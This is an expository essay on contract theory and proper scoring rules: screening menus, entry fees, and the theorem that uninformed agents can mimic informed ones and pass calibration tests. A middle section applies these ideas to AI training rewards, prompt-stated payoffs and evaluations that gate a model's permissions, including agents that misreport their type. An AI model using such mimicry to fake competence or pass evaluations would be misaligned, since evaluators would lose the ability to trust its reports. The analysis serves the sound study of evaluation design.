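# Reward contracts that separate capable AI models from models that only imitate competence

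## Hidden ability, contracts and menus

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies agreements between parties with different information. In its standard model, a *principal* sets the payments and an *agent* does the work or supplies the answers. The agent knows something the principal does not, often the agent's own ability. The principal can then try *screening*, which means designing offers so that agents of different ability choose differently or some of them refuse. For example, insurers charge less per dollar of coverage to customers who accept a large deductible (Arrow, 1984, *The Economics of Agency*). That policy appeals mostly to customers who expect few losses.

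The same problem arises with any person or system that answers questions. Suppose two agents give equally fluent and confident answers, but only one knows the subject. The principal asked because it lacks the knowledge itself, so it cannot tell from the text which agent has it. It has only the reports and, later, the results, such as whether a forecast came true or a program crashed. Users of language models are regularly in this position, since a confident response may be factually wrong, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out.

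### The terms

An agent's *type* is its hidden ability, knowledge and, where relevant, preferences. An *informed* agent knows the probabilities that matter or can do the task, while an *uninformed* agent knows no more than the principal. A *contract* is a rule the principal fixes in advance for turning reports and observed results into payments. A *menu* is a set of contracts from which the agent picks one. Some authors describe this choice as a report. In *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* (2022), for instance, the agent names a type, truthfully or not, and the principal applies the corresponding contract.

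A menu has to satisfy two conditions. The *participation constraint* requires that accepting be at least as good for the agent as refusing. A contract is *incentive compatible* when honest reporting is the agent's best choice, which for a menu means that each type does best by picking the contract meant for it. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, write this out for a producer whose cost per unit is either low, $\theta_L$, or high, $\theta_H$. Each contract names a quantity $q$ and a payment $t$, and the menu is incentive compatible when

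$$t_L - \theta_L q_L \ge t_H - \theta_L q_H \quad\text{and}\quad t_H - \theta_H q_H \ge t_L - \theta_H q_L.$$

A menu that pays each producer exactly its costs fails this test. If the costs are 1 and 2 per unit, the contract for the high-cost producer might pay 12 for 6 units. A low-cost producer who takes that contract spends 6 and keeps 6, whereas its own contract would leave it no profit. To prevent this, the principal has to leave the low-cost producer some profit, which Laffont and Martimort call an information rent. Here the able agent is tempted to pose as less able than it is, whereas with fluent answers the usual worry is that a less able agent will pose as a more able one.

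*Limited liability* caps how much a contract can make the agent lose. *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (2021) uses a strict version in which payments to the agent are never negative, so the agent never has to pay. Laffont and Martimort allow losses up to a fixed amount, such as the value of assets the agent already owns.

### What the agent is and what the agent does

Arrow split principal-agent problems into *hidden action* and *hidden information*. The older names, moral hazard and adverse selection, come from insurance, and Arrow thought they fit only special cases. A patient who cannot check how diligently a physician works faces a hidden action. A life insurer faces hidden information when its customers know better than it does which of them are likely to die young. Hidden information about the agent itself is called a hidden type.

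The textbook chapter *Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005) sorts cases with one employer and one worker by what each of them knows. If the employer knows the worker's ability but cannot see the effort, the action is hidden. If the worker knows its own ability from the start and the employer does not, the type is hidden. In a case between these two, neither side knows the worker's ability when they sign, and the worker discovers it on the job. This case matters for any agent that has to attempt a task before it can tell whether it can do it, because such an agent has no private knowledge of its ability to reveal when it chooses a contract.

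Hidden actions and hidden types need different remedies. When the action is hidden, the principal needs a payment that makes effort worthwhile, and one contract may be enough. When the type is hidden, a bigger bonus for success doesn't change what the agent can do during the job, so the contract can only sort agents by type. The two problems also occur together, and then they are hard for an outsider to tell apart, because an agent that fails a test may have been unable to pass it or may not have tried.

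### Two contracts

Take a task that either succeeds or fails, and let refusing be worth 0 to the agent. Contract A pays a flat 5. Contract B pays 10 for success and takes 5 for failure. An agent who succeeds 90% of the time expects

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 5 = 8.5$$

from B, and picks B. An agent who succeeds 40% of the time expects

$$0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 5 = 1$$

from B, and picks A. The principal now knows which agent is which before either has started work. Watching results would have been much slower. If the two kinds of agent are equally common, one success raises the probability of facing the strong one from 50% to only 69%.

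For an agent with success rate $p$, contract B is worth $15p - 5$, which exceeds 5 when $p$ is above 2/3. The agent's choice therefore shows only whether $p$ is above 2/3. For example, agents with success rates of 70% and 99% both choose B.

The example assumes that the agent knows its own success rate and cares only about its expected payment. A weak agent that mistakenly believes it succeeds 90% of the time will take B. A strong but cautious agent might prefer a guaranteed 5 to a gamble worth 8.5 on average, and would then look weak.

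Removing the flat payment and the penalty, separately and then together, shows what each contributes.

| Offer | What the weak agent expects from B | What the weak agent does | Success rate above which an agent takes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, and B with the penalty | 1 | takes A | 2/3 |
| A, and B without the penalty | 4 | takes A | 1/2 |
| B with the penalty, no A | 1 | takes B | 1/3 |
| B without the penalty, no A | 4 | takes B | 0 |

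With both gone, accepting B carries no risk of loss, so even an agent who succeeds once in a thousand tries expects to gain. The weak agent expects 4 and the strong agent expects 9, so both accept, and the principal can't use acceptance to tell them apart.

In the third row, removing A is alone enough to make the weak agent accept B, because with a penalty of 5 its expected payoff is 1, which beats 0. The weak agent refuses B only if the penalty exceeds about 6.67, where $0.4 \times 10$ equals 0.6 times the penalty. The strong agent keeps accepting until the penalty reaches 90. Any penalty between those two values would deter the weak agent and keep the strong one, but strict limited liability rules out all of them.

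The principal can keep A instead, but A is expensive because it pays 5 to every weak agent, including those who can do nothing and signed up only for the payment.

Sometimes no penalty is needed because the agent's alternatives are enough to keep it from taking the wrong contract. Rasmusen's chapter *Adverse Selection* (2005) has an example in which no contract ever charges the worker anything. Nine workers in ten have low ability and produce 10 half the time and 0 otherwise; the tenth has high ability and always produces 10. A low-ability worker will not work for an expected wage below 3, and a high-ability worker will not work for less than 2. Rasmusen notes that the reverse order would be more realistic, but chose this one to bring out a feature of the solution. The employer lets the worker choose between a flat wage of 3 and a contract that pays 3 for an output of 10 and nothing for an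 output of 0. The low-ability worker expects only 1.5 from the second contract and takes the first. The high-ability worker gets 3 from either one, so a one-cent bonus on the second is enough to make it the better choice. If the employer offered only the second contract, the low-ability worker would refuse it, since 1.5 is below that worker's minimum of 3.

Screening is not always worthwhile, though. In this example, the menu and a flat wage offered to everyone both earn the employer an average of 2.5 per worker. Hiring only high-ability workers and paying them 2 would earn 0.8, because there are so few of them. If 99 workers in 100 had high ability, this would earn 7.92, compared with 6.95 from the menu, so the employer would turn low-ability workers away.

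In all of these examples, the agent only picks a contract and then does the work. An agent who also chooses what to report has more room for *mimicry*, which means choosing reports strategically to secure the payment meant for an informed agent. Mimicry is a problem for contracts that pay for stated probabilities, including *proper scoring rules*, under which an honest forecast maximizes the forecaster's expected payment. There is a theorem that under certain conditions no contract can prevent mimicry.

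### Where a payment rule meets an AI model

A reward contract can be applied to an AI model through a training reward, a payoff stated in a prompt, or an evaluation whose score determines what the model is allowed to do.

In training, a grader scores the model's outputs, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more frequent. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a family of reward schemes that credit correct answers, penalize errors and allow *abstention*, in which the model declines to answer and receives a payoff set for that case. Abstention is contract A applied to each question. Much of the rest of the economics changes in training. Nobody asks the model whether it accepts the reward scheme, so the option to abstain is the only direct counterpart to the participation constraint. Limited liability also constrains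 the designer less, because a reward of −90 takes money from no one and the designer can choose any number.

A payoff in a prompt is a contract in words. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that tests tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$ points, and "I don't know" earns 0. For a model that is right with probability $p$, answering beats abstaining when

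$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. The number $t$ is the *confidence threshold*. At $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9, and at $t = 0.75$ it is 3. (The paper prints 2 for the latter, which would put the threshold at 2/3.) Contract B offered alone has the same form. Its penalty is half its reward, which gives a threshold of 1/3, as in the table. But the model receives no points in any ordinary sense. It receives a sentence about points, and whether it then behaves as if they mattered is a question for experiments.

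When an evaluation decides a model's permissions, the reward is access to tools, a computer or wider deployment. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, treat this access and the training reward as two versions of one reward schedule. Post-training can use intermediate values, while a permission either allows an action or forbids it. They note that basing the degree of deployment on evaluations is already standard practice among AI companies. How much the model values access depends on what it would do with it, which the evaluator may not know. An evaluation also needs to penalize wrong answers. Otherwise, the test is contract B without its penalty, and a weak model loses nothing by attempting every question.

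Economists have begun to model AI agents in these terms. Bergemann and colleagues define an AI agent's type as the actions it can carry out, its preferences over outcomes, its beliefs about the state of the world, and the quality of the information it will receive. The designer cannot observe ability or alignment, and has to secure both honesty and obedience because an agent might misreport its type and then ignore the instruction that follows. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends this to relationships in which an agent's current behavior affects its later permissions, and separates capability (what the agent can do) from authorization (what the designer lets it do). Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply hidden information and hidden action to systems in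 which one language model hands subtasks to others. A sub-agent has private information because the supervisor does not see everything in the sub-agent's context window (the text it is working from).

All of this work needs some account of what it means for a model to prefer one payment to another. Bergemann and colleagues offer two interpretations. In the first, a model's preferences are literally whatever training has left it optimizing for, even if nobody can say what that is. In the second, saying that a model has preferences means only that its choices are coherent enough to describe as if it were maximizing something. They expect commercial pressure to make AI systems more coherent over time. The second interpretation is enough for the two-contract example, but only if the model's choices are coherent. If a model takes B under one wording of the offer and A under another, with the same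 numbers in both, its choices reveal very little about its success rate.

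## Proper scoring rules and the reward for knowing more

A scoring rule pays an agent for stating a probability. The agent says that some event has probability $q$ and later receives $S(q,1)$ if the event happens or $S(q,0)$ if it doesn't. An agent who believes that the probability is $p$ therefore expects

$$p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0).$$

The rule is *proper* if no forecast ever gives the agent a higher expected payment than the honest one, $q = p$. It is *strictly proper* if every other forecast gives a lower one. The distinction matters because a rule that pays a constant amount is proper, as Border points out in *Convexity and incentive design*, but gives the agent no reason to prefer the honest forecast to any other.

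Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose an agent that forecasts probability $q$ receives $q$ if the event happens and $1-q$ if it doesn't, so that it earns more by putting more probability on what occurs. An agent that believes the probability is 0.6 expects 0.52 from forecasting 0.6 and 0.6 from forecasting 1. Healy (2026) shows in *ExpEcon Methods* that under this rule, every belief above one half leads to a forecast of 1, and every belief below one half to a forecast of 0.

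Weather forecasting produced the first solution. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to find a scoring rule that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly. McCarthy first stated the general condition for such a rule clearly in 1956.

### Why honesty is optimal under the Brier score

Brier's rule charges the agent the squared error of its forecast. Subtracting that charge from 1 turns it into a payment:

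$$S(q,1) = 1-(1-q)^2, \qquad S(q,0) = 1-q^2.$$

An agent with belief $p$ then expects

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] + (1-p)\left[1-q^2\right] = 1 - p + 2pq - q^2 = \left[1 - p(1-p)\right] - (q-p)^2.$$

The agent controls only the last term, which is zero when $q = p$ and negative otherwise. Honesty is therefore the unique best forecast.

Under this formula, misreporting lowers the agent's expected score by the square of the difference between its forecast $q$ and its true belief $p$. A difference of 0.4 lowers the score by 0.16, but a difference of 0.1 lowers it by only 0.01, so a small outside interest is enough to shift the forecast slightly. If the agent gains an extra $b$ per unit increase in $q$, its best forecast is $p + b/2$. *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions* (Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston, 2010) notes that the usual remedy is to use experts who have no stake in what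 the principal does with the answer. It also shows that a principal who knows exactly how the expert values each decision can sometimes design a rule that offsets the stake.

Caution can change the choice between contracts A and B, and it also distorts forecasts. A cautious agent moves its forecast toward the one that pays the same whatever happens, which under the Brier score is 0.5. An agent who values money by its square root and believes 0.9 does best by saying about 0.83. At the extreme, an agent who cares only about the worst case ignores its belief and picks the riskless forecast, according to *Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences* (Chambers, Healy and Lambert, 2019). One remedy is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, so that a score of 0.75 becomes a 75% chance. In theory, this makes an honest forecast the best choice for any agent who maximizes expected utility. The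 experimental evidence is mixed. Chambers and colleagues cite an experiment in which lotteries did worse than ordinary scoring rules, while Healy cites one with more favorable results.

### Each forecast is a bet

A forecast of 0.9 earns 0.99 if the event happens and 0.19 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 earns 0.75 either way. Choosing a forecast is therefore choosing a bet, and the scoring rule is a menu of contracts like A and B, with one for every probability between 0 and 1.

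Healy builds such a menu starting from three options: \$100 if the event happens, \$100 if it doesn't, or a certain \$75. An agent takes the first bet if its belief is above 0.75, the second if its belief is below 0.25, and the certain \$75 in between. The choice places the belief in one of three ranges. Adding more bets narrows the ranges, and with a bet for every probability the choice reveals the belief exactly.

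The menu also explains the shape of the payments. Plotted against the agent's belief $p$, the expected value of any one bet is a straight line. For the Brier bet attached to forecast $q$, the line is

$$1 - q^2 + (2q-1)\,p.$$

The agent picks whichever line is highest at its own belief, so an honest agent's expected score, $V(p)$, follows the upper edge of all the lines. Such an edge can bend upward but never downward, so $V$ is convex. The same argument holds for every proper scoring rule. For the Brier score, $V(p) = 1 - p(1-p)$, which equals 1 at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ and falls to 0.75 at $p = 0.5$.

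The construction works in reverse too. Take any smooth, strictly convex function $V$, draw its tangent at $q$, and pay the agent the height of that tangent at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't:

$$S(q,1) = V(q) + (1-q)\,V'(q), \qquad S(q,0) = V(q) - q\,V'(q).$$

An honest agent's expected reward lies on the curve, while a dishonest agent's lies on a tangent that is below the curve at its true belief. McCarthy and Savage established this correspondence between convex curves and proper scoring rules for finitely many outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved a version for general outcome spaces. The principal can therefore choose any convex schedule of rewards for certainty and find a matching scoring rule that makes honesty optimal.

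### Why better information earns more

If an event has a base rate of one half, an uninformed agent reports 0.5 and has an expected score of 0.75. An informed agent first sees a signal that moves its belief to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. Its expected score is 0.91 at either belief, so the signal raises the expected score by 0.16.

Convexity is what makes this difference positive. The two new beliefs average out to the old one, and the average height of a convex curve at two points is at least its height at the point midway between them. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, call the difference the information gain:

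$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(\text{new belief})\right] - V(\text{old belief}).$$

For the Brier score, this is exactly the variance of the new belief, here $0.4^2 = 0.16$.

The gain is an average, and a particular piece of evidence can lower the agent's expected score. Suppose an agent assigns a claim probability 0.9 and can look at evidence that will raise this to 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise cut it to 0.5. If it falls to 0.5, the agent's expected score drops from 0.91 to 0.75. But the average over both cases is 0.95, so the agent still does better in expectation by looking.

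*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) states the general result that if agents start from the same prior, the one with more information expects the higher score under any strictly proper rule. The shared prior matters because an agent who sincerely believes 0.9 when the evidence supports only 0.5 expects to score 0.91 but will average 0.59. An uninformed agent who bluffs by saying 0.9 also averages 0.59, but unlike the overconfident agent, it knows in advance that it will do badly.

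An agent can get a high score without knowing much, because some events are easy to predict. If everyone knows that an event happens 90% of the time, an agent with no further information can say 0.9 and expect a score of 0.91. Border cites the television weatherman in the film *L.A. Story*, who forecasts correctly days ahead because the weather in Los Angeles is always perfect. Meteorologists correct for this with a *skill score*, which is the forecaster's average improvement over a reference, such as the base rate, divided by the largest possible improvement.

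Dividing in this way can spoil the incentive for honesty, as Gneiting and Raftery warn. For a single forecast of an event with a base rate of 0.1, the largest possible improvement on the reference forecast is 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Errors in the first case therefore count 81 times as much, and an agent who believes the probability is 0.5 does best by reporting about 0.01. With many forecasts, the benefit of such hedging becomes negligible. Subtracting the reference score without dividing avoids the problem, because the agent's report can't change the amount subtracted.

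### Paying an agent to find out

An agent often has to work for its information, and it will do so only if the expected increase in its payment exceeds the cost. Under the Brier score, the agent in the example will acquire the signal if it costs less than 0.16. Multiplying every payment by 10 raises that limit to 1.6, and honest reporting remains optimal.

On the same budget, some proper scoring rules reward learning more than others. Chen and Yu compare rules under which an honest agent's expected payment always lies between 0 and 1. Scaled to fill that range, the Brier score pays 0.64 for the signal. The logarithmic rule, which pays according to the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome, pays 0.53. A cruder rule pays 0.80. It pays 1 if the agent's probability is on the correct side of one half and charges 1 if it is on the wrong side.

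The crude rule has a V-shaped value function with its lowest point at the agent's starting belief. Chen and Yu prove that this shape is best when the principal knows exactly what the agent could learn. But it yields a coarse answer, because agents who believe 0.6 and 0.9 choose the same bet. When the principal knows less, smoother rules do better. The Brier score is best in the limit where each new piece of evidence moves the belief only slightly, and the logarithmic rule is best when the agent keeps sampling something like a coin of unknown bias. Under the logarithmic rule, however, an agent who assigns probability 0 to something that then happens suffers an infinite loss. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) looks for the rule that maximizes the cost a cautious agent will bear to acquire a signal.

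Clemen (2002), in *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules*, treats scoring rules as contracts between a principal and an agent. Strictly proper rules reward expertise as well as honesty, so the principal can try to set payments that lead the expert to gather the amount of information that is best for the principal. Clemen finds conditions under which this works, but they require the principal to know a good deal about the expert's costs, because the right payments depend on them. In the example, if the signal costs the expert 0.3, the expert does no research under the unscaled Brier score but does it if the payments are doubled. If the signal costs only 0.05, doubling the payments wastes money. Clemen takes the need to know the expert's costs as an argument for keeping experts in-house instead of hiring consultants.

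Fang and colleagues suggest a way to get the right amount of research without knowing the expert's costs. The principal chooses a scoring rule whose value function equals the value of the forecast to the principal, so the expert produces a forecast only when it is worth more than it costs. However, this gives the expert the entire benefit. The principal could recover some of it by charging the expert up front, but setting the largest charge the expert will accept requires knowing the expert's costs.

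Letting experts sort themselves may not be worth much. *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband, 1989) models an agent of unknown expertise who can make its forecast more precise at a constant cost per unit of precision, when the principal can verify neither the cost nor the precision. In this model, self-screening tends to be much less valuable than competition between agents.

### Charging an entry fee

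The Brier score gets the uninformed agent to reveal its belief, but reporting 0.5 earns a guaranteed 0.75, so any agent would accept the contract. This is desirable for some purposes. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) defines *weak participation* as the requirement that an honest forecaster never expect a negative payment, whatever it believes. A principal who wants ignorant agents to refuse has to violate this requirement for some beliefs.

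The simplest way is to charge an entry fee. A fee of 0.8 lowers every payment by the same amount, so it doesn't change which forecast has the highest expected payment, and honesty remains optimal for anyone who accepts the contract.

| Agent | Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score | After the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, believes 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
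| Informed, believes 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Uninformed, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| Uninformed, bluffing | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.59 | −0.21 |

The informed agent accepts, and the uninformed agent refuses because it would lose money whether it was honest or bluffed. Any fee between 0.75 and 0.91 would separate these two agents. At a fee of 0.8, an agent accepts if its belief is below about 0.28 or above about 0.72.

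The fee has drawbacks. An informed agent who says 0.9 and is wrong loses 0.61, which strict limited liability forbids. The fee can also discourage research. If the agent has to decide whether to acquire the signal before it signs up, it will pay at most 0.11 for it, because refusing the contract is now better than signing up uninformed. Finally, the fee does not stop the overconfident agent from signing up, who expects to gain 0.11 but loses 0.21 on average.

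A more basic weakness is that the fee can deter a knowledgeable agent. Suppose the event is the toss of a coin that the principal suspects is biased, and a third agent knows the coin is fair because it has tossed it many thousands of times. This knowledge could be valuable, for instance to a principal who is about to bet on heads. But the agent assigns heads a probability of 0.5, so it expects a score of 0.75 and refuses the fee, just as the ignorant agent does.

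Lowering the fee to 0.75 or less would bring both agents back. A different scoring rule would not separate them either, because the value of a bet depends only on the agent's probability for the event, not on how the agent arrived at it. The two agents value every bet identically, so they accept the same ones. The problem extends beyond fair coins and entry fees. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (2019) cites a proof that, with a single expert, no contract attracts only the informed.

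## Why an uninformed agent can accept whatever an informed one accepts

The proof comes from *Contracts and uncertainty* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2007). In its model, a principal wants to know the probability of an event. An agent who accepts the contract reports a probability $q$, then receives $c(1,q)$ if the event happens and $c(0,q)$ if it doesn't. Either payment may be negative, in which case the agent pays the principal. The informed agent knows the true probability $p$. The uninformed agent makes no guess about it and accepts only if the contract is at least as good as refusing for every possible value of $p$.

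Screening fails even though these assumptions make it easier. An agent this wary of the unknown should be easy to deter, and Olszewski and Sandroni also assume that the informed agent reports honestly, so the principal doesn't have to give it an incentive to do so. Suppose an informed agent gains at least some fixed amount $\delta > 0$ from accepting, whatever the true probability is. Then, by the theorem, an uninformed agent can randomize its report so that its expected gain is positive whether or not the event happens.

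### An example with a coin flip

Olszewski and Sandroni illustrate this with a contract that, for $\delta = 0.1$, makes the following payments:

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Report $q$ of 0.5 or more | $(1-q)^2 + 1.1$ | $q^2 - 1.4$ |
| Report $q$ below 0.5 | $(1-q)^2 - 1.4$ | $q^2 + 1.1$ |

An honest agent who knows that $p$ is 0.5 or more expects

$$p\left[(1-p)^2 + 1.1\right] + (1-p)\left[p^2 - 1.4\right] = p(1-p) + 2.5p - 1.4.$$

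An informed agent's expected gain is 0.1 at $p = 0.5$ and rises to 1.1 at $p = 1$. The payments for $p$ below 0.5 mirror those above it, so every informed agent expects to gain at least 0.1 and accepts.

Every report is a bet on one outcome and loses at least 0.4 if the other occurs. An uninformed agent can address this risk by flipping a fair coin and reporting 1 on heads and 0 on tails.

| Report | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it doesn't |
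|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.35 | −1.15 |
| 1 | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| 0 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| 1 or 0, by coin flip (expected) | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The agent still loses 0.4 half the time, but it now knows the odds because its own coin sets them. Its expected payoff no longer depends on the probability of the event. The principal pays 0.35 on average for a report that depends only on the coin flip and contains no information about the event.

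This contract doesn't reward honesty. An agent who knows that $p = 0.5$ expects 0.1 from saying so and 0.35 from saying 0 or 1. A proper scoring rule would fix that but would make mimicry simpler. If the principal pays the Brier score minus a fee of 0.65, every informed agent again expects at least 0.1, and an uninformed agent gets exactly 0.1 by reporting 0.5, without flipping a coin.

### The game against nature

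The general proof treats the contract as a game. Nature chooses the probability $p$, and the agent chooses a lottery $\zeta$ over reports. Write $\zeta(1)$ for the agent's expected gain from that lottery if the event happens and $\zeta(0)$ for its expected gain if it doesn't. The agent's payoff is then

$$H(p,\zeta) = p\,\zeta(1) + (1-p)\,\zeta(0).$$

If nature had to choose first and show its choice, the agent could simply report $p$. That is what an honest informed agent does, and by assumption it gains at least $\delta$. The uninformed agent has to choose without seeing $p$, which looks much harder. But the minmax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928 and Fan later extended to games like this one, implies that the order of moves makes no difference as long as the agent can randomize:

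$$\sup_\zeta \min_p H(p,\zeta) = \min_p \sup_\zeta H(p,\zeta) \ge \delta.$$

Some lottery therefore gains at least $\delta/2$ against every $p$. (The bound is $\delta/2$ rather than $\delta$ because lotteries may approach the best value without reaching it.) Setting $p = 1$ and $p = 0$ gives $\zeta(1) \ge \delta/2$ and $\zeta(0) \ge \delta/2$, which completes the proof.

Going from "every probability has a good report" to "one lottery is good for every probability" looks like a fallacy. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, compares it to arguing that since every child has a mother, someone is the mother of all children.

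With two outcomes, the step has a geometric proof. Each report is a point whose coordinates are its payment if the event doesn't happen and its payment if it does. By randomizing, the agent can reach any point on the line between two reports, and so any point in the region the reports enclose. If no point in this region were positive in both coordinates, a straight line through the origin would separate the region from the points that are. The slope of that line corresponds to some probability $p^*$ at which no report has a positive expected payment. But an honest report of $p^*$ has an expected payment of at least $\delta$ at that probability, which is a contradiction.

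The proof still works for a risk-averse agent if each payment is replaced by its utility to the agent. It also covers informed agents who know $p$ only to within a small margin, provided that any payment to the principal costs the agent at least some minimum amount.

An even shorter argument applies to an uninformed agent who is willing to guess a probability. Such an agent values the contract exactly as highly as an informed agent with the same probability, and the informed agent would accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, show that this argument is equivalent to the one about randomizing. The most an agent can guarantee itself by randomizing equals the least the contract is worth to an agent with a definite belief who reports in its own interest. In the coin-flip example, both numbers are 0.35, because the contract is worth least to an agent who believes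 the probability is 0.5.

### More data does not help

Olszewski and Sandroni extend the theorem from one outcome to an endless sequence of outcomes, so the principal cannot rely on watching for longer to catch an uninformed agent. At the start, the agent announces a theory that assigns a probability to every possible future. The principal then pays or charges the agent in each period according to the theory and the outcomes so far. If every informed agent expects to gain at least $\delta$ from accepting, an uninformed agent can draw a theory at random and expect to gain on every possible sequence.

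This version also requires that the agent discount the future and that the contract be bounded, meaning that for each theory the agent could announce, there is a limit on the size of any single payment. The principal can make the limit as large as they like and vary it between theories. Together, these conditions ensure that payments in the distant future hardly matter. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, all payments after the hundredth period combined are worth less than a thousandth of one maximum payment today. Two sequences that agree for a long time therefore give nearly the same total, and this continuity allows the minmax theorem to apply.

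### Calibration tests

Statisticians had met the same problem when testing weather forecasters. A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. Someone who knows the true probabilities will pass this test in the long run. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass it too, whatever the weather turns out to be. The technical report came out in 1991, but according to Hart, several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result could not be true.

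The forecaster again has to randomize. Otherwise, nature can send rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and sunshine whenever it is 50% or higher. It then rains on every day with a forecast of 30% and on no day with a forecast of 80%. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual model, in which nature sees everything the forecaster does except the random draw.

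Hart's proof uses the minmax theorem. Suppose the forecaster may announce only 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%. If it knew how nature was choosing the weather, it could compute each day's chance of rain and announce the nearest permitted number. Rounding would add an error of at most 5 percentage points. Over 1,000 days, chance would add at most another 5 on average, so the total expected error would be at most 10. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy nature might use, and by the minmax theorem it has a single randomized strategy that is good against all of them. In general, $N^3$ days are enough to bring the expected error down to $1/N$, so a million days are enough for an error of one percentage point. The proof shows only that such a strategy exists, but others have since constructed explicit ones.

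Calibration is a weak standard. It is only one part of the squared error behind the Brier score. The other part, *refinement*, measures how well a weather forecaster sorts days into groups with different weather.

| Forecasts for dry, rainy, dry, rainy… | Average squared error | Calibration part | Refinement part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5… | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1… | 0 | 0 | 0 |
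| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9… | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

A calibration test passes a forecaster who always says 0.5 and marks down one who says 0.1 and 0.9, although the second forecaster's predictions are far more useful. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, use this example to show how easy the test is to pass. Measuring calibration with another bounded proper scoring rule wouldn't help, since a procedure calibrated under the Brier score is calibrated under all such rules, as Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating*.

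*Calibeating*, an earlier paper by the same two authors, recommends testing expertise by the whole Brier score, because a forecaster can always make the calibration part small. This works for comparing forecasters, but it doesn't give the principal a pass mark for a single forecaster. An average error of 0.25 may mean that the forecaster is ignorant or that the weather is as unpredictable as a coin toss. The 2011 survey by Foster and Vohra makes the same point about the logarithmic rule. The right pass mark depends on how random the weather is, so the principal would already need to know something important about the weather to set it.

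A forecaster with no knowledge can also pass stricter tests in the long run, including tests that check calibration separately on even-numbered days, on days after rain, or on any countable list of such subsets, even the list of every subset a computer program could pick out. Sandroni proved a more general result in 2003, described in the survey. If a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of periods and has at least a 95% chance of passing a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, then an ignorant forecaster can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, on every possible sequence of outcomes. Keeping the test secret gives little protection, because a random choice among tests that pass a truthful forecaster is itself a test that passes a truthful forecaster, so the same result applies.

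Olszewski and Sandroni point out that a test is a special kind of contract, with a high payment for passing and a low one for failing. Their theorem extends the logic of these results to contracts in general.

### What the theorem depends on

If the penalty in Contract B is large enough, an agent who succeeds 40% of the time refuses the contract, while one who succeeds 90% of the time accepts it. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only contracts that are worth accepting at every probability, and the weak agent here knows its success rate and refuses.

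The requirement that every informed agent must accept is the most demanding premise. An entry fee of 0.8 on the Brier score avoids the theorem's conclusion by turning away informed agents whose probability is near one half. Olszewski and Peski, in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, object to this requirement, arguing that a principal has no reason to pay for a forecast that wouldn't change its decision. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%, and who would take one today without advice, gains nothing from an expert who says 60%. Turning away some informed agents is therefore acceptable if the principal wants better decisions, but not if it wants to certify which agents are informed, because rejecting an informed agent is then the error it is trying to avoid.

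The theorem also assumes that any probability could be the true one, though it still holds if only extreme values are ruled out. If the principal knows that the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, an uninformed agent can guess 0.7, and an informed agent might know that 0.7 is correct, so the two value every contract equally. Screening becomes possible when the range of possible probabilities has a gap in the middle. Suppose the true probability is either 0.1 or 0.9. An agent who thinks both are equally likely assigns the event a probability of 0.5, which no fully informed agent would do, and the entry fee deters only the uninformed agent.

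The premise is more plausible for some questions than for others. A principal who knows very little about next year's inflation has no grounds for ruling out intermediate forecasts. For a question with a settled answer, such as whether a program contains a particular bug, a fully informed agent reports a probability of 0 or 1, which leaves the widest possible gap between forecasts. But many agents are only partly informed, and one that has read half the program may justifiably report 0.6. If the principal wants those agents to accept the contract too, it must again allow for intermediate forecasts.

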